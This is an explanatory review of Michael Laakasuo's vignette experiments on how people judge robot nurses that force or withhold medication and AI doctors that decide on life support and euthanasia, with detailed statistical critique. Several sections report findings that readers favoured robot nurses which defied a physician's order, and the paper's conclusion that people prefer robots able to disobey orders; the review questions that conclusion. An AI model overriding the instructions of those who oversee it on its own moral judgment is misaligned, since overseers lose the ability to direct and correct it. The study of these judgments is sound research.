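# Michael Laakasuo's studies of care robots, medical AI and patient autonomy

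## The research question and the interviews in Finnish care homes

Michael Laakasuo is a cognitive scientist at the University of Turku in Finland who studies how people judge the moral decisions of machines. His earlier topics included friendship, decision-making in poker, relations between groups and the evolutionary psychology of disgust, according to the Karel Čapek Center's profile, *Michael Laakasuo*. From August 2016 to August 2023 he led a research group in Helsinki called Moralities of Intelligent Machines. According to the University of Helsinki, the group wanted to know how people perceive robots that make moral decisions and what kind of morality people would like robots to follow.

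Two of the group's papers concern medicine. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (online 2022, in print 2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues conducted interviews in care homes and ran four experiments about a human or robot nurse whom a doctor orders to medicate a patient by force. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues studied decisions by human and AI doctors about life support and euthanasia. In both papers, the researchers asked whether people judge a medical decision differently when a machine makes it, and if so, which decisions.

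Moral psychologists had rarely studied medicine. In *Can robots have morals?*, a University of Helsinki press release on the nursing paper, Laakasuo said that the field had paid little attention to patient autonomy, especially when robots are the ones acting. As a small piece of evidence, the paper notes that the *Atlas of Moral Psychology*, a large 2018 handbook, has no index entry for medical ethics or personal autonomy.

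### Four principles and forced medication

Doctors and nurses often discuss hard cases in terms of four principles developed by the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Gillon (1994) summarised them for British doctors in *Medical ethics*. The first is respect for autonomy. Patient autonomy is a patient's right to decide about their own treatment, including the right to refuse it, and is why doctors must obtain informed consent before treating anyone. Beneficence is the duty to help the patient, and non-maleficence is the duty not to harm them. Because almost any treatment carries some risk, Gillon takes these two together in practice and says the doctor should aim for a net benefit with as little harm as possible. Justice covers the fair distribution of scarce resources, respect for people's rights and respect for morally acceptable laws.

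Gillon calls the principles *prima facie*, a term from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Each is binding unless it conflicts with another, and then the doctor has to choose between them. The framework contains no rule for that choice.

Forced medication, which means giving a patient medicine against their expressed will, is one of the most direct conflicts between autonomy and beneficence in medicine. A nurse must either override the patient's decision or withhold medicine that would benefit the patient's health. This is an everyday problem in psychiatry. *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* (Laureano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2024) reviews 35 articles from 14 countries and describes involuntary treatment as almost the only exception to the principle that healthcare rests on consent. According to several of the articles, a mentally ill person who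 can still decide about treatment should be allowed to, unless serious harm to their health is likely without it. According to some, treating the patient is legitimate when the illness seriously impairs their capacity to decide and the treatment is necessary, partly because it may help them recover their autonomy.

Much therefore depends on how far the patient can still deliberate. Gillon treats this as a question about the scope of the principle and thinks the answer varies with the decision. In his view, a severely impaired person may be autonomous enough to choose food and clothes, but not enough for others to respect a refusal of surgery.

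In the story that Laakasuo's group wrote for its experiments, a patient in compulsory treatment refuses to take a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take it, but the nurse has grounds to think it is not absolutely necessary. The story leaves out what illness the patient has and how well the patient can weigh the decision. Readers have to supply these details, so two people who disagree about the nurse may simply have imagined different patients.

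Laakasuo and colleagues also compare the case to the footbridge dilemma from moral psychology, in which pushing one person off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five others. People tend to condemn the push, and one explanation is that it uses a person as a mere means. Forcing medicine on someone is similar in that it overrides a person for the sake of a better outcome. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance is partial. An obvious difference is that the person the nurse overrides is also the one who is supposed to benefit.

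### How a vignette experiment works

Hospitals don't use robot nurses that can force medicine on patients, so researchers who want to know what people would think of them have to describe one. In a vignette experiment, people read a short story and judge what happens in it. The researchers write several versions that differ only in chosen details, such as whether the nurse is a human or a robot, and a computer randomly assigns each reader to one version. With enough readers, the groups should be similar in age, temperament and opinions about technology. If their judgments then differ by more than chance would readily explain, the change in the story is the likely cause.

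The measure in these studies is moral approval, the average of several ratings from 1 to 7, where a higher score means that the reader judged the decision more favorably. A simple design combines two settings of one detail with two of another, making four versions of the story, each read by a different group. The scores below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Invented approval scores | Nurse forces the medicine | Nurse respects the refusal |
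|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Robot nurse | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The robot scores 1.5 points lower than the human nurse when it forces the medicine, but the same when it respects the refusal. Averaging over both decisions hides this pattern, because it shows only a gap of 0.75 points, with the human at 5.25 and the robot at 4.5. Statisticians call the pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (human or robot) depends on another (what the nurse decided). Its size here is the difference between the two gaps, 1.5 minus 0. If the robot had scored 4.0 in the right-hand column, where the nurse respects the refusal, the gap would have been 1.5 in both columns and the interaction zero. The natural reading would then be that people disapprove of the robot whatever it does.

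The difference is also 1.5 along the rows, because forcing the medicine lowers the human nurse's score by 0.5 points and the robot's by 2.0. An interaction alone therefore does not show whether people are especially hard on a robot that uses force or especially pleased with one that refrains.

### The asymmetry effect

Laakasuo's group uses the term "human-robot moral judgment asymmetry effect" (asymmetry effect for short) for the finding that people judge the same decision differently when a machine makes it, even when the preceding events and the consequences are identical. In these studies, people usually judge the machine's decision less favourably. Laakasuo and colleagues stress that the effect appears with some moral problems and not with others, and that no existing theory predicts which ones. The Research Council of Finland has granted €550,000 for 2024 to 2028 to Laakasuo's current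 project, which aims to find such a theory. The funding record, Research.fi's *New Moralities of Intelligent Medical Technologies (NU-TECH)*, describes a model that should predict from first principles how, when and why people find a medical machine's decision less acceptable than a human's.

This effect is different from a broader reluctance to let machines decide. In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, in medicine and elsewhere, and traced the dislike to the belief that machines lack a full mind. Their finding concerns whether a machine should decide at all, while Laakasuo's experiments asked people whether a decision the machine had already made was right.

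A decision is not automatically worse because the wrong decision-maker made it. Laakasuo and colleagues give the example of a child. Most people would say that a child should not make grave moral decisions, but if someone forced a child to make one and harm followed, they would probably judge the child more leniently than an adult.

In the 2025 paper, Laakasuo and his colleagues reason that if the machine's lack of a mind were the whole explanation, approval should fall for every decision a robot makes, as in the version of the invented table with no interaction. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a person can object to a robot having the power to force medicine on anyone and still be relieved when it decides not to. In an experiment, that relief could hide the objection.

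### Thirty interviews about a robot nurse

The nursing paper opens with a field study of people who may fairly soon be cared for by robots. Between October 2017 and June 2018, a trained anthropologist interviewed 30 residents of nine homes for the elderly in three large cities in southern Finland. The 18 women and 12 men were aged 69 to 97, with an average age of 80. Most interviews took place in the residents' own apartments, and the others in a library, lounge or lobby of the home.

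The interviewer first asked each resident what they thought a robot was and what the word brought to mind. The interviewer then read out a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force, asked for thoughts and feelings about it, and asked how the resident would see the same situation if the nurse had been human. After that, the residents largely led the conversation. Two of them were reminded of recent losses and stopped discussing robots, talking instead about their own autonomy and the morality of care institutions. At the end, the interviewer read out questionnaire statements on robots and on morality for the residents to rate. The transcripts came to 57,000 words. The researchers counted the words for emotions in them and marked the passages about the story or about robots in nursing. They published only the reactions to the story.

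Aversion and fear were among the most common reactions, and the patient's loss of autonomy was mainly what provoked them. Many residents became so absorbed in that loss that they forgot there was a robot in the story. This is the study's most telling observation, because the interview had started with questions about robots. How strongly residents reacted also depended somewhat on how much care they needed. Those who still managed most of their daily lives felt the threat more strongly, while a few of those who needed the most care supposed they would get used to anything.

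When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, the residents disagreed. Some thought a human would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing and so would be deliberately violating the patient's will. Many others thought the patient could at least appeal to a human nurse for reasons or sympathy. A woman of 73 said a human nurse "could at least themselves clarify from the doctor" what the order meant. A woman of 91 worried that with a robot she could not know whether the doctor had ordered the medicine at all.

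These residents accepted the doctor's authority, but the robot could not, in their view, question the order, come back with the reason and explain it to the patient. They described the robot as cold, distant and impossible to negotiate with. An 85-year-old man preferred to trust another person, "who's a mammal like me". Not everyone rejected the robot outright. An 83-year-old woman thought a robot could well carry out some tasks, but that this one should not have forced the medicine, since it wasn't necessary.

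The residents were judging the machines they could picture in 2017 and 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT made it ordinary to ask a computer a question and get a fluent answer. The group's written versions of the story do not mention whether the robot can hold a conversation. Some of the coldness may therefore come from the residents imagining a silent robot, and the interviews do not show how they would have responded to one that explained itself.

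The interviewer also asked who was responsible for the forced medication. Two thirds of the residents, which would be about 20 people, named the supervising doctor or whoever had programmed the robot. Laakasuo and colleagues do not report how many named each. When the story had a human nurse instead, about half the residents held the nurse responsible, but they considered the doctor highly responsible in both versions. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible, but they were adamant that the robot was not.

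Laakasuo had been interested in this problem from the beginning. In *How do you punish a robot?*, an early University of Helsinki article about his project, he wondered how anyone could punish a machine that had made a fatal mistake, short of kicking it to pieces. The nursing paper suggests that the robot may be so unnerving because it cannot bear responsibility. It draws on the philosopher Michael McKenna, who compares holding someone responsible to a conversation in which people express feelings and negotiate how to behave. A patient cannot negotiate with a robot that is unable to take part in such a conversation. This interpretation fits what the residents said about negotiation, but the researchers did not test it.

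The interviews cannot establish that people judge robots more harshly than humans. Every resident heard the version with forced medication, so nobody reacted to a robot that respected the patient's refusal. The residents always responded to the robot first and only then imagined a human nurse, so they were comparing a story they had heard with one they had to make up. They also talked about autonomy partly because the story was about overriding a patient. The authors add that younger people might have had other worries and been more open to automated decisions.

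The group can hardly have discovered the theme of forced medication in the care homes, although the paper presents the interviews as the step that revealed autonomy and trust as the residents' central worries and so led to the studies. A footnote on sample sizes dates the design of the studies to 2015, two years before the first interview, and the residents were already responding to a story about forced medication. The interviews do provide reasons, in the words of people who may one day depend on such machines, for caring whether whoever gives the medicine can be questioned. Only a comparison between separate groups, with some people reading only about a human nurse, can show whether the robot itself makes the act worse.

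## Experiments on nurses who obey or defy an order to medicate by force

### The story and the ratings

All the experiments in the nursing paper use the same short story, set in 2035 at a university hospital in Central Finland. For half the readers, the nurse is Lena, an experienced 35-year-old, and for the other half it is Lena-X, an advanced nursing robot. The nurse has to give patients medicine as the chief physician instructs, and readers learn that ignoring those instructions may put lives at risk. A patient in involuntary treatment then refuses medicine that the physician has ordered. Lena knows from experience, and Lena-X from its database, that the medicine is not indispensable. Laakasuo and colleagues wanted readers to understand that it would help, but that the patient could recover without it.

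In one ending, the nurse obeys the physician and forces the patient to take the medicine. In the other, the nurse defies the physician and respects the patient's will by not giving the medicine. Most versions don't describe what happens to the patient afterward.

The moral approval score in these experiments averages readers' ratings of ten statements, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Seven statements describe the nurse's actions as appropriate, morally right or necessary, or as serving the patient's interests, health, mental well-being or rights. The other three describe the actions as insensitive, offensive or inhumane, and the researchers scored these in reverse.

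People who agreed with one favourable statement tended to agree with the others, so averaging them is statistically reasonable. But in the story the patient's rights conflict with the patient's health, and the scale combines both into one number, so a low score does not show whether readers thought the nurse had neglected the patient's rights or the patient's health.

### A penalty for using force

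The experiments begin with Study 2 because the group counted the care-home interviews as Study 1. The researchers set up a small laboratory in a public library in Espoo, next to Helsinki, where 135 visitors read the story on laptops behind partitions while headphones played steady noise. Readers rated the robot nurse 0.97 points lower than the human nurse when the nurse forced the medicine, but judged the two equally when the nurse respected the refusal.

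The interaction between nurse and decision was statistically significant (F = 4.93). F compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them, and in these experiments a value above about 3.9 counts as significant. If the four groups were about equal in size, the published F values imply that using force lowered the human nurse's score by only about 0.2 points, against 1.1 for the robot. The paper's abstract cites this experiment as evidence of a general preference for nurses, human or robot, who respect the patient's autonomy, but in these data the preference comes almost entirely from the robot's scores.

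Study 2 was a pilot with about 34 readers per version, and its result was fragile. In the University of Helsinki master's thesis *Do Cute Nursing Robots Get a Free Pass?*, Lukin (2020) almost certainly analysed the same data. The number of participants, the number of women and the average age all match, and the experiment ran on software that Lukin credits to Laakasuo. Lukin averaged 16 statements instead of ten, and most of the extra six are about the nurse rather than the decision, such as whether the nurse is skilled, is likeable or should be dismissed. On this longer scale, the interaction was not significant (F = 3.06).

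The later experiments largely remove that worry. They all used the ten-statement scale, and the interaction was significant every time, in Finnish and English, in the library and online. The researchers also registered their plans for Studies 3 and 5 in advance.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | What else the story varied | Robot's penalty for using force, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 |
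| Study 3 | 981 people online | Nurse's competence | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| Study 3B | 403 Finnish students | Nurse's likability | 0.85 if likable; no figure for unlikable |
| Study 4 | 267 library visitors | Whether the patient died | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died |
| Study 5 | 500 people online | Human or AI chief physician | 1.44 as published; probably about 0.7 |

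The abstract gives 2,150 participants for the four main experiments, which exclude Study 3B. But the paper's figures for those experiments add up to 2,103 people recruited and 1,883 included in the analysis.

The published figure of 1.44 for Study 5 is probably the sum of two gaps, one under a human physician and one under an AI physician, which would make the average penalty about 0.7. If 1.44 were the average, Study 5 would have by far the largest penalty, and its ratings would have to be about twice as spread out as those in the other experiments, which is unlikely with the same scale.

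A penalty of 0.6 to 1 point on a scale from 1 to 7 is moderate, at somewhat more than half the typical spread of opinion among people who read the same version.

The wording of the scale might lower a robot's scores. In the Finnish questionnaire that Lukin reproduces, the word for "insensitive" can also mean "without feelings", and the word for "inhumane" can mean "not human". Readers could agree that both words described a robot's actions without thinking the actions wrong. But if the wording were the cause, the robot should also have lost points when it respected the patient, and it did not.

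### Competence, likability and a cute face

The penalty may arise because people expect a robot to be bad at nursing. Study 3 tested this by adding a description of the nurse's recent work. The nurse either performs tasks with great precision and is praised by colleagues for its abilities, or makes constant mistakes and is considered unfit for the job by colleagues. Laakasuo and colleagues recruited 1,200 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded those who failed attention or comprehension checks or lacked native-level English.

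The robot's penalty was nearly the same under both descriptions, so a belief that robots are clumsy cannot be the main cause. Doubts about a robot's judgment remain a possible cause. A machine can measure out medicine precisely and still be bad at deciding when to use force on someone, and nothing in the story reassured readers that the robot could decide this well.

Readers preferred the human nurse, Lena, to defy the physician when she was competent, but when she was incompetent they rated her 0.35 points higher for obeying than for defying. This makes sense, because a nurse who keeps making mistakes is in a poor position to overrule a doctor. Readers preferred the robot to defy the physician whether or not it was competent.

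Laakasuo and colleagues conclude from this that competence matters when people judge humans but not robots, but their data do not support so broad a claim. Competence had the largest effect in the experiment (F = 88.19), and that effect did not differ significantly between the human and the robot (F = 1.33). The robot that used force got its worst ratings when it was also incompetent. The researchers themselves write, in their summary of all the experiments, that competent nurses, both human and robot, generally did better.

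A narrower and more plausible claim is that competence changes whether people want a human nurse to obey, and does so less for a robot. The test of this claim is the three-way interaction between nurse, decision and competence, which was borderline (F = 3.70, p ≈ 0.05), so the claim is a reasonable hypothesis for another experiment.

Study 3B, which appears only in the paper's appendix, provides weaker support. The researchers recruited 403 students by emailing Finnish student unions and offering a raffle for cinema tickets. The likable human nurse was popular, punctual and willing to work overtime, while the unlikable one was unpopular and sometimes late. The likable robot had a long-lasting battery and a good operating system, while the unlikable one needed constant recharging and updates. Readers again preferred the unlikable human to obey, and there was no reversal for the robot. The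 three-way interaction was not significant here either (F = 2.97).

The two descriptions are hardly equivalent, since being late for work can reflect on a nurse's character but a weak battery doesn't reflect on a robot's. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the experiment's low statistical power. The students also found the story more believable when the robot was the defective one.

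In a second experiment, Lukin tested a different trait, cuteness, with 214 people recruited mainly through university mailing lists and Facebook groups. Everyone read about a robot nurse, shown with one of three altered pictures of the face of Pepper, a Japanese social robot. The faces ranged from not cute to cute, and they made no significant difference to the ratings. This was a weak test because the picture was at the top of the page, so people could answer without looking at it again. Two participants also reported that they had not immediately connected the picture with the robot in the story.

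### When the patient dies

For Study 4, the researchers again used a laboratory in a library, this time in central Helsinki. They added a final sentence to the story, saying either that the patient's condition was unchanged the next day or that the patient died that day from a sudden bout of illness. They were interested in moral luck, which is judging a decision by an outcome that the decision-maker did not control.

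The death lowered approval of the nurse whatever the nurse had decided, and by about as much for the human as for the robot. The robot's penalty for using force was significant whether or not the patient died. Laakasuo and colleagues infer that people object to the robot's decision for some reason other than seeing it as more harmful. This inference goes too far, because readers' reactions to a death from sudden illness do not show whether they feared that a robot would injure or terrify the patient while forcing the medicine. The death is also not clearly a matter of luck when the nurse has withheld the medicine, because readers have already been warned that ignoring the physician can endanger lives.

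In the University of Helsinki press release on the paper, which Medical Xpress (2022) republished in September, Laakasuo said that perhaps the most worrying finding was that people held the human nurse more morally responsible than the robot for the patient's death. The published paper does not report this result. Laakasuo and colleagues mention that they collected ratings of trust and responsibility, but they left the results for a later publication. The press release gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or whether it depended on the nurse's decision.

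The finding is still credible, because most of the care-home residents had also held the doctor or the programmer responsible rather than the robot. It also fits the approval ratings, since people can approve less of a robot's decision without blaming the robot for the consequences.

Other statements in the press release have weaker support. It presents human sensitivity and empathy as necessary for patients to accept an AI's decisions as readily as a person's, but none of the experiments varied how sensitive or empathetic the robot was. It also concludes that people still want other people to care for them, but the experiments asked participants to judge one decision, and the published results do not cover who they would want as a nurse.

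### Orders from an AI physician

In Study 5, the order came from either a human chief physician or an advanced AI called Walter. The robot's penalty was about the same under both. If people disliked the robot's use of force because no human was making the decision, a ward with a robot nurse and an AI physician should have seemed worst to them, but it did not. This is a little surprising because residents in the interviews had worried about whether a human was behind the robot's orders.

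When the nurse refused the order, readers approved more of defying the AI than of defying the human doctor. They approved most of the robot that defied the AI, which scored significantly higher than the average of the other three disobedient nurses.

The high score for a robot nurse that defied an AI looks like the sum of two separate advantages, one for defying an AI and one for being a robot that refuses. There was no sign of a three-way interaction (F = 0.06), so the score doesn't seem to reflect any extra approval for one machine defying another.

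Laakasuo and colleagues write that robot and human nurses who refused did not differ significantly in Study 5, but their own statistics suggest that they did. When groups are about equal in size, the F values for the two separate comparisons of robot with human (one for using force, one for refusing) add up to the same total as the F values for nurse type and for the interaction. In Study 5 the latter two are 2.46 and 30.95, a total of about 33. Subtracting 25 for the force comparison leaves about 8 for refusing, twice the value needed for significance. The difference, roughly 0.4 points, must favour the robot, because its overall average was close to the human's even though it was rated much lower for using force.

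The students in Study 3B seem to have reacted in the same way. The interaction was very large (F = 45.70), but the overall difference between robot and human was not significant, which can only happen if the robot regained much of its loss by refusing. There was no such bonus for refusing in Studies 2 and 3, so it is less dependable than the penalty.

The group first emphasized the bonus for robots that disobey. They had posted a preprint of the work by June 2019, and the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes it as suggesting that disobedience for the sake of a patient's autonomy may be more acceptable from a robot than from a human. The published paper moves this idea to a footnote, where Laakasuo and colleagues agree that their results could reflect greater tolerance of disobedient robots. They chose to write about the penalty for robots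 that obey "for simplicity", because the robot that obeys always gets the lowest approval.

### Autonomy, disobedience and inaction

In their abstract, Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles such as personal autonomy. The experiments cannot establish this because, in every version, the nurse who respects the patient's autonomy also disobeys the physician and does nothing to the patient's body, while the nurse who violates it obeys and acts. Readers may have cared about the patient's autonomy, the nurse's obedience, or whether the nurse acted.

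Someone might think, for instance, that a robot should never use physical force on a person, whoever ordered it and whatever the patient wants. They would give the same ratings the group found, scoring the robot that forces the medicine low and having no complaint about the one that doesn't. But they would not particularly want robots that weigh principles against orders, and might well prefer a robot that is unable to use force.

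The nurse who refuses may also be right about the medicine. Lukin points out that a nurse who knows the treatment is unnecessary seems to have caught the doctor in a mistake. Readers who approve of the robot's refusal may be doing so because of the information in its database.

Laakasuo and colleagues offer their own alternatives. People may want robots that can question inhumane orders, or they may generally prefer humane treatment. They may also give little weight to one person's order when it conflicts with another person's freedom. The paper does not discuss inaction.

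In Study 5, readers approved more of a nurse refusing an order from an AI than one from a human doctor, even though the patient's wishes were the same in both cases. Respect for autonomy alone would not produce that difference. The result is some evidence that readers also gave weight to the order itself, and more weight to a human doctor's order.

Two changes to the story would help distinguish between the explanations. In one version, the physician tells the nurse to leave the patient alone and the nurse forces the medicine anyway, so violating autonomy means disobeying. In the other, the patient asks for a medicine that the physician has forbidden, so the robot has to act to respect the patient's wishes. The group's conclusion would be much stronger if people still favoured the robot that did as the patient wanted in both cases.

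People may approve of one act of disobedience without wanting robots that can disobey, because such robots could also defy a doctor who was right. Participants read about a single decision and never compared two robots, and Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if asked to choose between them.

Another problem is that the story describes the two nurses differently. Lena "decides" to obey or defy the physician, while the robot "calculates" that one or the other is better. Calculating that it is better to force medicine on someone sounds colder than deciding to do so, but the word may do no harm when the robot leaves the patient alone. The wording could therefore contribute to the interaction as well as to a general dislike of the robot. Laakasuo and colleagues describe their English text for Studies 2 and 4 as a rough translation and say that the Finnish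 original is more balanced. But Study 3 was originally in English, and its robot also "calculates". It obeys "regardless of" the patient's will, while the human obeys "against" it. In Lukin's second experiment the robot "decides", but there was no human nurse for comparison.

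## Experiments on AI doctors, life support and euthanasia

### A man in a coma

For their 2025 paper, Laakasuo and colleagues mostly used a story about a patient who cannot express any wish, unlike the patient in the nursing story, who refuses treatment. It takes place in 2051, when machine learning lets physicians predict medical outcomes accurately. The patient, Andy, has been in a coma for five years since a traffic accident, and a ventilator keeps him alive. A human or robot doctor reviews his case and concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness. Depending on the version, the doctor then either turns the ventilator off or keeps it on.

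Turning off life support is passive euthanasia, which means letting a patient die by withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. The researchers chose it because it is less controversial than giving a lethal drug. In a 1995 Canadian survey that they cite, 85% of the public approved of withdrawing treatment from a competent patient who was unlikely to recover, and 76% approved when the patient was incompetent and the family asked for it. In Andy's story, nobody asks for treatment to be withdrawn, readers don't learn what he would have wanted, and no relative has a say.

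The moral approval score averages ratings of six statements, three of them scored in reverse. One statement is that the doctor did what was right, and another is that such a decision is morally wrong. The abstract gives 5,837 participants for the eight experiments, but the samples the researchers analysed add up to 5,785.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Comparison | AI's penalty for turning life support off, in points | AI's penalty for keeping it on, in points |
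|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 628 people online | Robot and human doctor | 0.76 | None detected |
| Study 1b | 301 Czech volunteers | Robot and human doctor | 0.52 | None detected |
| Study 2a | 285 Finnish speakers | All-AI and all-human team | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Study 2b | 401 English speakers online | All-AI and all-human team | 1.04 | Not tested |
| Study 3 | 1,154 English speakers online | All-AI and all-human team | 0.63 | None detected |
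| Study 4 | 830 people online | Robot and human doctor; the patient asks to die | 0.43, averaged over four procedures | Not tested |
| Study 5 | 1,089 people online | Competent robot and competent human doctor | 0.15, not significant | 0.47 |
| Study 6 | 1,097 people online | AI doctors only | No human comparison | Not tested |

The researchers preregistered all eight experiments but ask readers to treat them as exploratory, because none of their hypotheses held consistently and they gave up on testing predictions from theory. They also reordered the experiments to make them easier to follow. A borderline result in this paper therefore deserves less trust than a preregistered result normally would.

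### Turning the ventilator off

In Study 1a, readers rated the robot 0.76 points lower than the human doctor for turning the ventilator off, and about the same for keeping it on. The interaction was clear (F = 14.68). If the four groups were about equal in size, the human doctor scored roughly 0.9 points higher for turning the ventilator off than for keeping it on, while the robot scored only about 0.1 points higher. The researchers had not expected readers to prefer turning it off.

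Study 1b repeated the experiment in Czech, with volunteers from a research website, science-fiction conventions and online fan groups. They also rated the robot 0.52 points lower for turning the ventilator off, even though such volunteers might be expected to be unusually friendly to robots.

In both experiments, the doctor who predicts that Andy will not wake up also decides whether to keep him on life support. A reader who distrusts the robot's prediction therefore has a reason to object when it turns the ventilator off, and much less reason when it keeps Andy alive. Laakasuo and colleagues give a similar explanation, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer. They suggest that people who doubt the doctor's judgment will prefer to keep life support on, because turning it off for someone who would have woken up is a worse mistake than keeping it on for someone who never will. If that is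 right, the penalty reflects distrust of the robot's prognosis more than a belief that machines should not make such decisions.

### AI in the command chain

In Studies 2a and 2b, one doctor recommends turning the ventilator off, and a second doctor reviews the recommendation and makes the decision. The researchers compared an all-human team, an AI advising a human junior physician, and an AI advising a robot. The more AI the team included, the less people approved. The all-AI team scored 0.81 points below the all-human team in the Finnish sample and 1.04 points below it in the English-speaking sample.

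The published comparisons imply that having an AI make the recommendation while a human still decided lowered ratings by about 0.3 points in the Finnish data and 0.5 in the English data. The researchers tested the all-human team only against the other two teams combined. Judging by the margins of error, only the English difference would be significant by itself. The evidence that people object to an AI that only gives advice is therefore reasonable, but weaker than the evidence for the overall trend.

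Study 3 added a team in which a human advises a robot, and a decision to keep the ventilator on. Each participant rated both decisions. As before, approval of turning the ventilator off fell from the all-human team to the all-AI team, by 0.63 points. Approval of keeping it on showed no such trend, and Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people approved of this decision equally whoever was involved.

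Their own statistics suggest otherwise for the robot that makes the decision. If it had lost approval only for turning the ventilator off, the F value for its overall penalty would be about the same as the F value for the interaction between decision-maker and decision. The two are almost identical in Study 1a (14.55 and 14.68) but far apart in Study 3 (23.34 and 3.87), so in Study 3 the robot probably lost some approval for keeping the ventilator on as well.

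That interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The analysis also appears to treat each person's two ratings as coming from two different people. If people who approve of turning the ventilator off tend to disapprove of keeping it on, which seems likely, this makes the interaction look more certain than it is.

### Competence, explainability and accuracy

Study 5 tested whether doubts about the robot's ability explain the penalty. The researchers described the doctor as competent or incompetent, in almost the same words as in the nursing experiments. Each participant again judged both endings.

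When both doctors were competent, the robot's penalty for turning the ventilator off was only 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from -0.07 to 0.37. That interval lies entirely below the penalties in Studies 1a and 1b, so the gap probably shrank, as the idea of playing it safe predicts. But the competent robot was also rated 0.47 points lower than the competent human for keeping the ventilator on. The idea doesn't explain that difference, because leaving the ventilator on doesn't risk Andy's life.

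Judging from the published F values, the robot's penalty among incompetent doctors was roughly 0.5 points for turning the ventilator off and 0.3 for keeping it on. Averaged over both descriptions, the penalty was about the same for either decision (F = 0.31 for the interaction). The Study 1a pattern, in which the robot was penalized for only one decision, did not recur.

The researchers write in their abstract that perceived incompetence partly explains the asymmetry effect. This explanation fits the results for the decision to turn the ventilator off, but describing the robot as competent did not remove its disadvantage overall.

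Competence raised approval of both the human and the robot, and the two increases did not differ significantly (F = 1.01). This is further evidence against the nursing paper's claim that competence matters for humans but not for robots. The 2025 paper also says the robot nurse's penalty was smaller when the nurse was incompetent, but Laakasuo and colleagues had reported a slightly larger penalty for incompetent nurses than for competent ones.

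Study 6 examined explainability, meaning whether the AI can clearly explain how it reached its decision. Every participant read about a competent AI that turns life support off. For half of them, the AI used a method that it called easy to explain, such as a decision tree, and briefly described how this led to the decision. For the rest, it used a method such as a deep neural network and said why its process was hard to explain. The AI also stated how often its past predictions had been correct, which the researchers varied randomly between 77% and 97%, and said this was much better than a senior human doctor could do.

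People rated the explainable AI 79 for explainability and the unexplainable AI 48, but their moral approval was only 0.21 points higher for the explainable AI. Each extra percentage point of accuracy added about 0.02 points to approval, so an unexplainable AI could make up the difference by being 12 percentage points more accurate. Explainability and accuracy each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval.

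In their abstract, Laakasuo and colleagues list limited explainability as another partial explanation of the asymmetry effect. But as they acknowledge when discussing Study 6, the experiment had no human doctor to compare with the AI, so it had no asymmetry to explain. Even if people find human doctors much easier to understand, an effect of 0.21 points could account for only a modest part of the 0.76-point gap in Study 1a. The AI's explanation also described how its method worked, whereas the care-home residents had wanted someone who could question an order and come back with the reason. Study 6 did not test that.

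### A patient who asks to die

Study 4 used a different story. An elderly patient with a terminal illness is awake, feels that he is suffocating and repeatedly asks the doctor, Roger or the robot Roger-X, to help him die. There are four versions of what the doctor does:

- never starts the respirator (withholding treatment)
- starts it and later removes it (withdrawing treatment)
- relieves the patient's suffering with a treatment that kills him as a side effect (dangerous treatment)
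- intentionally ends his life with a drug (medically assisted death)

In the abstract, Laakasuo and colleagues write that the gap between AI and human doctors disappeared for active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection or the removal of a respirator at the patient's demand. The University of Turku's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* (2025), also reports that the gap disappeared when the patient was awake and asked for euthanasia, "for example, by lethal injection".

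In the results, people approved of the robot less overall, by 0.43 points. The gap was significant for medically assisted death, withholding treatment and dangerous treatment, but not for withdrawing treatment. The abstract is therefore wrong about lethal injection. It also contradicts the general discussion, where the researchers write that they observed the asymmetry effect only for medically assisted death. The abstract describes removing a respirator as active euthanasia, while the introduction defines withdrawing treatment as passive.

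That leaves withdrawing treatment, which most resembles Andy's case. The robot scored 0.29 points lower there, with a 95% interval from -0.11 to 0.70. With only about 100 people reading each version of the story, the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish no gap from one of 0.7 points, nearly as large as the gap in Study 1a. Such results are often mistaken for proof of no difference. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of those that discuss a non-significant finding make this mistake.

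The result also doesn't show that the gap was smaller for withdrawing treatment than for the other procedures. A gap can be significant in one condition and not in another even though the two gaps hardly differ. To show that they differ, researchers need to test the interaction or compare the sizes of the gaps directly, as Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interaction effect*. In his blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that two identical experiments could easily produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 by chance, even though the first looks like strong evidence and the second like none. Their results would be only about 1.1 standard errors apart, and researchers usually want about two before they call a difference significant.

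The same calculation can be done for Study 4. If the gap was 0.29 points for withdrawing treatment and averaged 0.43 across all four procedures, it must have averaged about 0.48 for the other three. The difference is 0.19 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.47 points either way. In the researchers' planned analysis, the interaction between doctor and procedure was not significant. The simplest reading is that people approved less of the robot by a similar amount whatever the procedure. The researchers would expect this if people simply objected to a decision-maker without a mind.

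They make the same mistake when they suggest that participants penalized the robot in particular for medically assisted death. Compared with the other procedures, approval of this one was 0.35 points lower for the robot, which was significant, and 0.23 points lower for the human, which was not. But these drops differ by only 0.12 points, and each has a margin of error of about 0.3.

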